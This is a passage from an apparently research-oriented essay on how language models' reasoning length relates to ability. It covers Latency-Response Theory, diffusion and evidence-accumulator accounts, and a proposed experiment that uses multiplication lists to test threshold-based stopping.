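Xu and colleagues tested more than 80 open models on 600 mathematics problems from four sets. They used two prompts, treated each combination of model and prompt as a separate test-taker, and kept 138 for analysis. Ability and speed had a strong negative correlation in all four sets, so stronger models tended to write longer traces. This is consistent with the finding that a model's longer attempts at one problem fail more often, because this correlation compares different models.

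The correlation between ability and speed, ρ, makes reasoning length informative about ability. The formula for the precision of an ability estimate includes the term 1/(1 − ρ²), which equals 1 when ability and speed are unrelated and 2.78 when ρ is −0.8, the value in the paper's main simulations. The gain in precision matters most when there are few questions. In a test on three of the problem sets, the average error in predicting a model's answers to new questions was 0.183 with reasoning length and 0.269 without it.

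Using length to estimate ability can produce surprising rankings. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen3-30B-Thinking answered 15 correctly with an average of 5,168 tokens, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct answered 14 correctly with 5,922. Latency-Response Theory ranked the Instruct model higher because longer traces generally went with greater ability. A diffusion analysis would rank the Thinking model higher, because a model that takes longer to reach similar accuracy has a lower drift rate. Latency-Response Theory uses length to predict a model's future scores, whereas a diffusion analysis is meant to explain how the model reached its answers.

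The estimated speed also depends on the experimental settings. One of the two prompts asked for a clear and concise solution, the software discouraged repetition, and traces could not exceed 10,240 tokens. The theory also assumes that length and correctness are unrelated given the model's ability and speed and the question's properties. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some models may write long, wrong traces on hard questions, which would conflict with the single correlation the theory assumes for all models.

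### What researchers can do with language models but not people

A psychologist cannot run exactly the same decision twice, because people remember questions they have answered. Researchers can restart a language model from the same text hundreds of times, including from the middle of a trace. Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens of reasoning from finished traces and had Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases when only the problem came before the trace, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. In a similar test on traces written after irrelevant text, the share that the model gave its highest confidence rating rose from 41% without the irrelevant text to 85% with 16,000 tokens of it. The reasoning was identical in both conditions, so the surrounding text must have changed how the model judged it and when it stopped.

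Researchers can locate the commitment point in each trace by forcing answers, so they don't have to assume a constant tail. They can also use answer probabilities and probes to estimate how much support an answer has when the trace ends, without converting tokens into units of evidence.

### An experiment that could reject an accumulator

A decisive experiment needs evidence of known strength and a model that is free to stop early. Researchers could give an open model a list of 400 multiplications, such as 47 × 38. Each result would count as a vote for "even" or "odd" according to its hundreds digit. Within a list, every item would favour the same answer with a probability of 55%, 60% or 70%. The model would work through the items in order, stop when its confidence was high enough, and report which answer the list favours. If forced to answer before any reasoning, it should be right about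 half the time. If it did much better than that, it could answer correctly without working through the list, and the items would need to be harder.

Researchers would measure time by the number of finished multiplications, so wordiness would not affect it. They could see the text after the last multiplication and leave it out. They would run each list many times at a fixed temperature and assign low or high effort at random.

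Random assignment matters because traces that a model makes long on its own may also differ in other ways. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports that on questions with genuinely uncertain answers, a randomly assigned instruction to reason longer lowered accuracy by 17.3 percentage points, although the effect varied between models and reversed in one. When the analysis instead used the number of steps the models wrote, longer reasoning was associated with higher accuracy.

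If the model accumulates votes to a threshold, it should stop when one answer is ahead by a certain number of votes. Researchers would estimate this lead for each effort setting from the 60% lists alone. If they estimated leads of 5 votes at low effort and 10 at high effort, they would predict the following results for the other lists.

| Chance that an item favours the correct answer | Low effort, lead of 5 | High effort, lead of 10 | Full count |
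|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 73% correct after 23 items | 88% correct after 76 | 400 items |
| 60% (used for fitting) | 88% correct after 19 items | 98% correct after 48 | 400 items |
| 70% | 99% correct after 12 items | Over 99.9% correct after 25 | 400 items |

The lead also predicts the distribution of stopping points, including its long tail. Doubling the list to 800 items should barely change how much work a model does if it stops at a threshold, but would double the work if it counts everything. A fixed threshold would fail the test if one lead per effort setting could not predict both accuracy and the number of items counted, or if the model counted many more items when the list was longer.

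The next test would restart the model from chosen points in partial traces. An answer might lead by 4 votes after 6 items in one trace and by 4 votes after 40 items in another. If the same items are still to come, a model with a fixed threshold should be equally likely to stop soon in both cases. Two hundred continuations from each point would measure a probability near 50% to within about 7 percentage points. If the model stopped more often after 40 items, its threshold might fall over time, or it might be using a timer. Restarting from points where the votes are tied would help separate these explanations, because a timer would make stopping as likely at a tie as at a lead of 4, while a falling threshold would still make it more likely at the lead of 4.

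Researchers could also edit the evidence by changing one finished result from "odd" to "even", along with any running count. This would increase the lead from 4 to 6 without changing the length of the trace. If the lead controls stopping, the model should stop sooner. If the edit made the model's forced answers more confident but had no effect on when it stopped, support for the answer would not control stopping.

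Researchers could then extend the same tests to ordinary two-choice questions, where there are no votes to count, by replacing the lead in votes with the log odds between the two forced answers. As a check, they could let the model finish its reasoning many times from the same point and record how often it reached each answer. They would have to exclude traces that had already stated an answer, because the forced answer might repeat it.
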